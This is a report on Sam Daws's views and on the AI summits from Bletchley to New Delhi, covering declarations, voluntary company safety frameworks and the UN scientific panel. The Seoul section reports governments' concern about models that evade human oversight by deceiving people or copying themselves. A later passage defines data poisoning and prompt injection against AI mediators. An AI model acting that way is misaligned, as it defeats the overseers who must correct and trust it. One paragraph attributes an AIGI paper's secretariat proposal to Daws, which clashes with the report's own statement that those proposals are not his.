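# Sam Daws on the AI summits, from Bletchley to Paris and after

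## Who is Sam Daws, and what have they said about the AI summits?

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence, each run by its host government. The first, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, the United Kingdom and the United States led it, and China and a few other countries attended. South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. France followed with the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, as CISS's *The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out.

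Sam Daws is a former UN and British government official who now advises the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the University of Oxford. Their field is multilateral diplomacy, which involves many states and usually runs through a standing body such as the UN. Daws has said very little in public about the AI summits, though they have said a good deal about how the world might govern AI.

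### Career

Daws has worked in multilateral diplomacy for 35 years, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Sam Daws* page. Their most senior UN post was as First Officer to Secretary-General Kofi Annan in New York. They held that job from 2000 to 2003, and left Oxford for it before finishing a doctorate on reform of the UN Security Council, according to the University of Oxford politics department's profile, *Sam Daws*.

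In London, Daws was a senior research analyst on multilateral policy at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. They were also Deputy Director (UN) in the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister was then co-chairing the UN panel on the creation of the Sustainable Development Goals. Outside government, Daws ran the United Nations Association of the UK and represented the United Nations Foundation in the UK.

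Daws has written or co-edited 14 books that come out of the same work. They include *The Oxford Handbook on the United Nations*, with Thomas Weiss, and *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, whose fourth edition Daws wrote with Loraine Sievers. Their shorter pieces cover topics such as how the UN's electoral groups came about and how states share out the Council's non-permanent seats. This expertise in who gets to take part, and on what terms, shows in how Daws talks about AI. The publication list on the politics department's profile stops in 2021 and has nothing on the AI summits.

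At AIGI, Daws is mapping what the UN, regional bodies and "minilateral" groups (small groups of states chosen for a purpose, such as the G7) are doing about AI. His Oxford Martin School biography lists fourteen organisations in the mapping, including the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), the G20, the OECD and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The aim is to find opportunities for policy coordination and interoperability, which means that countries' rules can work together without being identical. The list doesn't include the AI summits, perhaps only because they are a series of meetings with no standing organisation behind them.

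Several of Daws's other roles are relevant to interpreting what they say. They direct the policy consultancy 3D Strategy, are designing a diplomacy network called multilateral.ai, and advise DiploAI, a company that supports AI-powered regulatory analysis for manufacturers. They have also advised the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. They are an associate of Oxford's China Centre, and in 2025 Wenzhou Business College in China made them an honorary professor for contributing to understanding between China and the West on AI governance.

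None of these jobs involved running a summit. By contrast, Henry de Zoete, also a senior adviser to AIGI, was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* page, de Zoete led the UK's work on Bletchley and on setting up its AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models, and then co-led the UK's negotiations for Seoul. Daws's biographies mention nothing comparable, so Daws's comments on the series are best read as those of an experienced outsider.

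### The talk before Seoul

The only direct comment by Daws on the summit series found so far dates from 18 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. He made it at OxPeace, an Oxford conference on peace-making and peace-building. The University of Oxford's podcast listing, *Sam Daws*, gives the talk's title as "AI and Peace and Security: the opportunities and challenges". The captions that the University of Oxford (2024) published with the recording look machine-made and garble some words. For instance, they read "UN Bletchley meeting" where Daws very probably said "UK".

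In a talk of nearly 23 minutes, Daws spent less than half a minute on the AI summits, as part of an overview of international efforts on AI. They mentioned Bletchley and its follow-ups, one due in South Korea the next week and another in France six months later. They explained that the interval was six months rather than two or three years because the technology was moving so fast. The closest they came to a judgement was "It's a good example of a mini lateral that included China." No assessment by Daws of what Bletchley or any of the three later summits achieved has been found.

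Immediately after this brief remark, Daws said that China was very concerned about being excluded from bodies such as the OECD that draw up AI principles, and was therefore promoting its own global governance initiative and working through groups such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the BRICS. In that context, Bletchley's merit was its membership, which was small enough to convene quickly and included China. Daws did not discuss what the governments had agreed. The label suits the earlier summits better than Paris. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the limited participation at Bletchley and Seoul with the Paris meeting, which France presented as AI's equivalent of the UN climate conferences.

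The six-month rhythm did not last either. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, but Paris came nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a full year after Paris. The gaps grew even though the reason Daws gave for meeting often, the speed of the technology, had hardly weakened by 2026. It is not known whether Daws has a view on this.

Safety, the subject of the Bletchley meeting, came ninth in the talk's list of risks. Bias was first and the climate cost of AI's electricity use second, followed by misuse, surveillance, weapons and the danger of an arms race. The order need not be a ranking, but other parts of the talk suggest that Daws did not want safety in the narrow sense to crowd out the other risks. They thought it worthwhile to study artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that becomes smarter than people and no longer shares human values, but warned that attention to it could distract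 from problems AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also raised the opposite worry, that billions might go into branches of AI that stay "too stupid or inaccurate to be of value". That worry now looks wrong for the leading models, though Daws was speaking only of some branches of the field.

Daws relayed a comparison between setting AI safety standards and setting design standards for a car while it is moving. A standard agreed one day may no longer apply the next, because the AI model has changed. This is a reason to meet often, but also a reason to doubt that any meeting can settle much, and Daws did not reconcile the two.

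Daws expected AI governance to be a patchwork, with summits as one part of it. Power is spread among more rivals than before, and states are cautious about what they share because AI has military uses. He therefore expected most regulation to be national or regional, like the EU's AI Act, with international principles to guide it and two-country dialogues, such as between the United States and China, to build trust.

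The UN got far more of Daws's time. They expected the Secretary-General's advisory board on AI to recommend new institutions modelled on existing ones, and they named the three models then under discussion:

- the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries build civil nuclear power and also monitors and enforces the rules;
- the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as a way for researchers and officials to track a fast-moving subject together;
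- the International Civil Aviation Organisation, where states agree safety standards internationally and then apply them at home with the private sector.

Daws presented this as a forecast and did not say which model they preferred. The climate panel has been the closest model so far, since the UN now has a 40-member scientific panel that assesses evidence about AI. Daws also pointed to the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states were then negotiating, and to a General Assembly resolution on AI that had passed under US leadership with more than 130 co-sponsors, including China. The resolution understandably appealed to someone with Daws's background, because it had China's support and the backing of far more countries than had attended Bletchley, where China was also present.

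Daws also thought membership mattered because computing power and talent cluster in a few countries. Models built there reflect those countries' idea of a good life, and developers' priorities for using AI may differ from those of the poorest billion people. Daws compared this with medicine, where researchers first designed drugs around the male body and later found that women's bodies responded differently. Daws argued that, to be "robust and legitimate", global AI needs contributions from many cultures, from women as much as men, and from indigenous peoples whose knowledge is scarce online.

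Daws also saw a difficulty in drawing on more cultures, which is that it brings more disagreement about values. Attitudes to women and to LGBTQ people differ between societies, and Daws described those in the Global South as more conservative. Many countries are also a long way from taking part at all. Daws described access as a pyramid, with electricity at the base, then computers and phones, then an internet connection, and AI at the top.

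Being included in talks is also of limited use to a delegation that cannot follow the subject. Daws had worked with the Simon Institute the year before, at the Geneva missions of Kenya and Costa Rica, to train diplomats from the Global South in AI governance. Daws suggested that AI itself might narrow the gap. A country like Palau, with a tiny foreign ministry, could use it to summarise the entire negotiating position of the United States or China on climate change. The foreign ministries Daws had spoken to were interested, but worried about bias and the security of their information.

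### From Seoul to New Delhi and after

On 5 June 2024, two weeks after the Seoul summit, Daws spoke to the Oxford Technology & Security Nexus at Nuffield College, Oxford. According to the University of Oxford notice, the talk was to cover multilateral institutions and AI, and the UN negotiations then under way. The notice does not mention Seoul, so it is evidence only of what occupied Daws that summer.

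Daws's name next comes up in connection with the summits in February 2025. A week before the Paris summit, AIGI published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how the series should continue. Daws is not one of its thirty authors, but the acknowledgments thank Daws and two other people for suggestions that "significantly improved this document". They do not specify which suggestions Daws made or whether Daws agreed with the result. The paper notes that even its own authors do not necessarily agree with every recommendation, and a person thanked for comments is committed to less than an author is. A second AIGI paper from 2025 also thanks Daws for feedback. Neither paper's proposals can be taken as Daws's opinion.

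Daws attended the New Delhi summit and, on 20 February 2026, asked two questions from the floor at a session on AI in diplomacy. Researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center had organised the session to present a project on AI tools for negotiators. The transcript in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) spells the name "Dawes", but the speaker is clearly Daws, because the speaker's introduction mentions AIGI, multilateral.ai and Kofi Annan.

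The first question was how to ensure that the data and models that inform negotiations represent the world's cultures. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, answered that culture is embedded in language, so models need to represent more languages. Ramos recalled a Namibian delegate who found a UNESCO draft on AI ethics too individualistic and contrasted it with the African philosophy of Ubuntu, in which a person exists through others. Another panellist, Robyn Scott, mentioned a Swiss model trained on more than 100 languages from the start.

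Daws's second question, about trust, was what can be done about data poisoning and prompt injection if AI is to act as a neutral mediator in a dispute or assist a human one. Data poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in the text a model reads so that it acts on them. Daws got less of an answer this time. The chair, Michael McQuade, agreed that hostile negotiations create opportunities for such attacks and called it "a very complex world".

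Daws had raised both questions in the OxPeace talk two years earlier, saying that AI might help a mediator find a way to a settlement, but that the parties would worry about who was "pulling the strings inside" and whether someone had hacked it. Daws asked them again at a summit, though neither question was about the summit or what governments should agree there.

A month later, on 25 March, Daws sat on a panel about humanoid robots at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on economic cooperation held in China. Dawn reported that Shen Dou of the Chinese technology company Baidu told the panel that people could start worrying only once the technology existed. Daws was more cautious, saying that policymakers had to balance innovation with safeguards on data use, safety and job losses. They pointed to a framework that Singapore had issued in January for AI agents, systems that carry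 out tasks on a user's behalf. According to The Star's *Are humans becoming data for robots?* (2026), Daws thought the framework would be useful as "a million 'lobsters'" began to interact in the world, a reference to OpenClaw, an open-source agent then popular in China. In 2024 Daws had predicted tens of millions of agents "quite soon". Their example of good governance at Boao came from a single country, as one would expect from the patchwork view.

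Daws's other remarks of 2026 are mostly about China, and only brief accounts of them are available. Pandaily, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported a dialogue at Renmin University in Beijing under a headline quoting Daws as saying "China Can Make Special Contributions in the Next Decade". *Ex-UN official*, a listing on the news aggregator PulseAugur, summarises that report and gives the subjects as China's lead in humanoid robots, digital sovereignty for the Global South (roughly, countries' control over their own data and systems) and three-way cooperation on robotics standards.

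On 1 April 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN published a short opinion video with Daws, *A roadmap for AI governance, starting in Asia?* According to its blurb, Daws argues that AI governance is hard but that a roadmap already exists, with Asia and China as "a key breakthrough". "Breakthrough" is CGTN's word, and a state broadcaster has an interest in presenting China that way. Daws had also commended Bletchley two years earlier for including China.

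## What did Bletchley, Seoul and Paris achieve, and how did the emphasis change?

The summits produced statements by governments, voluntary promises by companies, and a few reports and bodies that have outlasted the meetings, but no binding agreements. Bletchley focused mainly on the dangers of the most capable AI models. By New Delhi, the official declaration no longer mentioned these dangers, although some of the work on them that began at Bletchley and Seoul continues.

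### Bletchley, November 2023

China, whose presence at Bletchley Daws singled out, also backed the summit's declaration. In all, 28 countries and the European Union did so, according to the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The others included the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and three African countries: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

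The governments were most worried about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were modest. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies that could differ from country to country. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. The declaration bound no state or company to any specific action.

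A smaller group went a little further on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI that it was important to work together to test new models. China was not in this group, so at Bletchley it was included in the agreement on general principles but not the one on testing.

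Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The article cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's testers that access. The Politico report came only six months after the summit, so it shows delay rather than a final refusal.

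Two other outcomes have lasted better. The UK government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI safety institute. The United States announced its own the same week. The UK government also told Parliament that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on what frontier AI can do and what risks it poses.

Bengio's team released an interim version of the report at Seoul and the final one shortly before Paris. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The report imposes no obligations, but it gives governments the common body of evidence they said at Bletchley they wanted. It's probably that summit's most durable result.

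### Seoul, May 2024

Seoul produced more detailed promises than Bletchley, but without China. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same governments that had backed safety testing at Bletchley, agreed the Seoul Declaration. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and neither lists China. Brazil and Ireland, which had backed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand were new. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, notes that China did not rule out taking part later.

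The ministers were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. They said that a model could pose a severe risk if it could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

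#### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Most were American, and the others included Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Mistral from France. MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined by the week before the Paris summit, MiniMax and 01.ai from China and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

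AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an online collection of AI policy documents, shows what the companies promised. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release. It would set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable and explain how it planned to keep risks below them. If it could not do so, "in the extreme" it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit. The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

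Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The eight signatories not on METR's list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies. Two in five signatories had therefore not kept the promise that was easiest to check. However, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year, which suggests that the Paris deadline had some effect.

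The frameworks are mostly vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They acknowledge that the criteria are demanding for a young industry, but they also calculated that a company matching the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so a lack of know-how doesn't fully explain the low marks. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development.

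The promise to stop developing or deploying a model has fared worst. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in only eight. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, the company argued that less responsible developers would take the lead if it stopped while others carried on.

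Williams and Freund reacted badly to the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk, and an escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional. The new policy is still hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed at Seoul. However, the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic (2026) did. Williams and Freund add that if no company can realistically stop alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation.

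Some regulation has followed. As Stelling and colleagues describe, companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. So a practice that was voluntary at Seoul now has some legal force in two large markets. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the summit, because Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, before Bletchley. Seoul spread the idea to more companies and countries.

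#### The network of institutes

The leaders at Seoul also declared their intention to link their AI safety institutes in an international network, which they set up later in 2024. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name omits "safety", but the network still works on how to test advanced models, and in 2026 it published a document on best practice.

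The UK's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (2026), lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. All but Kenya signed the Seoul Declaration. The network's technical work has continued through changes of government and shifts in policy emphasis, but the network hasn't spread much beyond the countries that started it, and China is still not a member.

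### Paris, February 2025

France co-chaired the third summit with India and made it much bigger, with participants from more than 100 countries. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust theme. More than 800 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere had taken part in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024.

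The new projects reflected this wider agenda. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, launched a platform to support AI in the public interest. The Paris summit was the first in the series to discuss AI's use of energy. The French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) announced a group of 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, that would work to reduce AI's environmental impact.

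France also used the summit to promote its own AI sector. It announced commitments to invest more than €109 billion in the sector over the next few years, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* describes this as a private investment plan for France that President Emmanuel Macron announced. The investment plan was a success for the host rather than an agreement among the governments at the summit. CSIS judged that France's approach made consensus much harder to reach but helped the country attract investment.

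#### Who signed the statement

The final statement called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), dated 11 February 2025, has 60 signatories: 58 countries (including China and India), the European Union and the African Union Commission. The English version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60.

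Other counts of the signatories differ. CSIS gives 61, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has 73 entries, because it includes bodies such as UNESCO, the OECD and the company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, for very different reasons. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. The Prime Minister's spokesperson told Reuters more bluntly that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest".

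Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason. The best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Britain wanted a firmer text, at least on security and governance, while the United States was wary of firm rules in general, so a single redraft could hardly have satisfied both.

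### What changed in the declarations

The United States and the United Kingdom rejoined the signatories a year later, endorsing the final declaration in New Delhi in February 2026 alongside China. When the declaration was released, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it. A later, longer list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

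The declaration was widely supported but very light on commitments. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and governments mostly just "take note" of the initiatives it lists. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. It could still endorse the declaration, presumably because doing so committed it to nothing.

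The table compares what governments wrote about risk, innovation and development in the main declaration from each summit.

| Summit | Risk | Innovation | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier AI, through misuse or loss of control | A passing reference to "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
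| Seoul, 2024 | A "broad range of risks", with particular responsibility for frontier developers | A goal alongside safety and inclusivity | Closing digital divides between and within countries |
| Paris, 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information, and no others by name | A main priority, together with avoiding market concentration | Closing digital divides, first in the list of priorities |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No use of the words "risk" or "frontier"; voluntary measures on security | Wide adoption of AI for economic growth | Affordable access to AI, which runs through the whole text |

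Governments had already raised development at Bletchley, where they wrote about the digital divide and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Innovation became a goal in its own right at Seoul, so the emphasis had begun to shift before France took over. The sharpest change was in how governments treated risk between Seoul and Paris. At Seoul they described how a model might help to build a biological weapon. Nine months later, at Paris, the only risk they named was the threat to reliable information. They did commend Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, and "note" the companies' voluntary commitments, but they added nothing to that work.

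The companies' promises changed in the same way. At New Delhi, AI developers agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages. IAPS calls this a retreat from the Seoul commitments, which included thresholds and a promise not to build models that are too dangerous. Hosts also continued to use the summits to attract money. India announced infrastructure pledges of more than $250 billion, well over twice the French figure.

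### Was the change a mistake?

IAPS, one of the critics, describes New Delhi as continuing an official shift away from frontier AI, and contrasts the mild declaration with company leaders' statements at the same event. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. If they are even roughly right, governments dropped the subject at a bad time. RUSI expressed a similar worry in its call to avert an "AI safety winter". Britain raised a related concern when it complained that the Paris statement was weak on national security.

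Defenders of the change put inclusion first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Paris summit that most developing nations were being "left out in the cold" while a few companies and countries raced ahead. His remarks, published on the UN website, were about access to AI rather than attendance at Bletchley, but they support the case for a broader meeting. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, also argued in Paris that the Global South should not be left behind. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed the New Delhi summit as a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Daws has not publicly taken either side.

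The defenders are right that the early summits left out most countries. The number of countries backing the main declaration rose from 28 at Bletchley to 58 at Paris and 90 at New Delhi, and the number of African countries rose from three to seven to twelve. A meeting about the dangers of models built in California may not look like a priority to a government whose people mostly lack access to AI. The argument that those dangers are theoretical is weaker. The ministers at Seoul were concerned about weapons and loss of oversight, and governments don't usually wait for a disaster before preparing for dangers of that kind.

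It's less clear that including more countries required dropping frontier risk. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which has the most detailed passages on severe risk in the series and a full section on inclusivity. Only 27 countries signed it, far fewer than 90, and China was not among them, so a much larger group might not have accepted the same language. But the statement does suggest that the hosts' choices mattered as well as the number of countries. France and India both wanted investment, which is hard to promote at a summit about catastrophe.

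Work on frontier risk went on after Paris, though the critics are right about the declarations. Bengio's report has continued, the institutes still meet, and the EU and California have written safety frameworks into their rules. The loss was political, because heads of government had begun to state jointly which risks they would not accept, and the thresholds their ministers planned at Seoul would have been the next step.

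## How should future summits be run, hosted and connected to the UN?

Daws has not published a plan for the AI summits. The closest thing to one is a remark about the network of AI safety institutes that leaders announced at Seoul. In December 2024, at a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, Daws said the network could help countries' AI rules fit together across regions, but only if it broadened its membership and agenda to matter more to the Global South. The captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Interoperability of AI Governance* (2024) contain many errors but are clear on this point. The network still has the same ten members.

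Daws's other suggestions at the workshop were about AI diplomacy in general. Daws said governments should share their thinking while they are still drafting their rules, because once a region has negotiated a common position, it is very hard to reopen. They also wanted more use of groups that cross regions, such as the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. They called the UN the "go-to" body, which regional and minilateral efforts could feed into, but saw no desire among its members for regulation or enforcement. Daws thought that would probably change only after a major AI accident. Daws did not discuss who should host the summits, how often they should meet or who should attend.

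### The AIGI plan for the summits

Velasco and colleagues answer those questions in the most detail. Writing just before the Paris summit, they judged Bletchley and Seoul successful but thought that improvised meetings would lose momentum as other AI forums multiplied. Above all, they recommend that the series keep its focus on "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful ones of the day, because no other forum concentrates on them. They then discuss five elements of a summit.

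Hosts now emerge informally, which makes it hard to plan ahead. A fixed rotation, as in the G7, is predictable but may hand the summit to a country that isn't ready. Bidding, as for the UN climate conferences, tends to produce committed hosts but favours rich ones. Rotation between regions spreads the role more fairly, though some regions have less capacity to host. Joint hosting, which Britain and South Korea tried for Seoul, shares the cost but can end in deadlock. Velasco and colleagues recommend rotating between regions and letting countries within each region bid, with a core group of leading AI countries choosing the host two years ahead. They also favour neutral venues, so that the major AI powers attend.

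**Secretariat.** A host can run everything with a small team, as G7 presidencies do, but much of the know-how disappears when the presidency ends. A permanent secretariat like ASEAN's could track whether governments and companies keep their promises. But it would cost money, require long negotiations and need to be based at an organisation that everyone trusts. The OECD would not be acceptable to China, which is not a member. Daws recommends a small core team that stays from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by each host.

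**Participants.** So far each host has chosen who attends, which is quick but changes the membership every time. A fixed membership allows more focused talks but can look elitist. A core group with invited guests is more flexible, though the core members and guests may clash. Opening the summit to every country gives it the most legitimacy but probably the weakest results. Velasco and colleagues propose two tracks. In Track 1, leading AI countries would negotiate on advanced AI, with the main AI companies attending at least as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and cover how AI can serve the public.

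Summit hosts set their own agendas, so topics shift from year to year. Parallel workstreams, as at Paris, involve more people but are hard to keep coherent. A steering committee, which the Global Partnership on AI has used, gives continuity, but its members may struggle to agree. Velasco and colleagues prefer a model from the Council of the EU, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. The previous, current and next summit hosts would plan together, and a committee of Track 1 members would keep a roadmap covering several years. Each host would still choose the Track 2 topics.

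Holding summits every six months keeps up with the technology but strains smaller governments and leaves little time to carry out earlier promises. Annual summits are easier to prepare, but governments react more slowly to new developments. The paper proposes an annual summit with a smaller technical meeting in between, where the core group would review progress and discuss the latest scientific evidence.

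The sixth recommendation is to keep in regular contact with the UN and the institutes' network, for example by coordinating meeting dates. Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building the secretariat within six months, and to settle the rules on participation within a year.

The weakest part of the plan is the membership of Track 1. The provisional list of 15 countries and the EU includes China but no country from Africa or Latin America. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement and belongs to the institutes' network, yet it would drop to Track 2. The criteria, such as AI capability and having major developers within one's borders, make sense for negotiating with companies but have little to do with who would suffer if a model caused a catastrophe. The proposal to give companies a place in Track 1 also deserves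 some caution, since two of the thirty authors work for Google DeepMind.

### The UN track

Velasco and colleagues advised the summits not to become a universal forum, and the UN has meanwhile built one. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The countries that signed the Paris statement five months later reaffirmed both commitments. They also promised to align their governance efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication".

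Member states did not settle the details until August 2025, when the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set up a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The panel must produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

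The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Neither body may deal with military AI. At the 2024 workshop, Daws argued for bringing AI and security back to the UN, including the Security Council, but the military part of that work has to happen outside these two bodies.

The panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, 2026). The experts had taken three months over it (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). One problem they identified was the lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026). Evaluating agents is close to the work of the safety institutes, which suggests that the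 UN track won't leave technical safety entirely to smaller groups.

The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. In comments published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, had hoped that it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", presumably a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN.

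The results were much smaller. The resolution had provided only for a summary by the co-chairs, which recorded support for closing gaps in access to AI, building skills and computing capacity in developing countries, and protecting human rights and children. The meeting also led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines. Chatham House thought this could strengthen countries' collective position but could not counter the technological dominance of the United States and China.

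The second Dialogue has a harder task, because its co-chairs must consult governments and agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when members may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, took up the role only in October 2026. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, advises them to use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass".

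#### The panel AIGI wanted

AIGI researchers had proposed a rather different panel while governments were still negotiating. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested three layers:

- a council of 40 member states, which would approve the experts and the annual report;
- a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, who would draft the report;
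- four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each, on capabilities and risks, social and economic impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development.

Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote to the report, but changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. The UN's climate panel works by consensus, which Morse and colleagues thought too slow for AI. They wanted governments involved because a report that states have approved is more likely to influence policy.

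The General Assembly left out the council of states. The panel's co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year, but governments have no vote on the report. The panel can form working groups as it sees fit. Its members must disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the AIGI plan would have barred people with current industry ties from the drafting committee.

The actual panel is better protected from governments but less well protected from companies. It is also simpler, which probably helped it finish a first report in three months. The drawback, as Morse and colleagues foresaw, is that governments can more easily ignore a report they never approved. The common understandings due in 2027 will be the first real sign of whether they do.

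### From New Delhi to Geneva and the UAE

The next two summits show how much of the AIGI plan governments have adopted. Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028.

| Element | AIGI recommendation | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Regional rotation with bids, settled two years ahead | Switzerland volunteered in June 2025 and secured the role in February 2026 |
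| Secretariat | A small team that stays between summits | Swiss ministries run the preparations |
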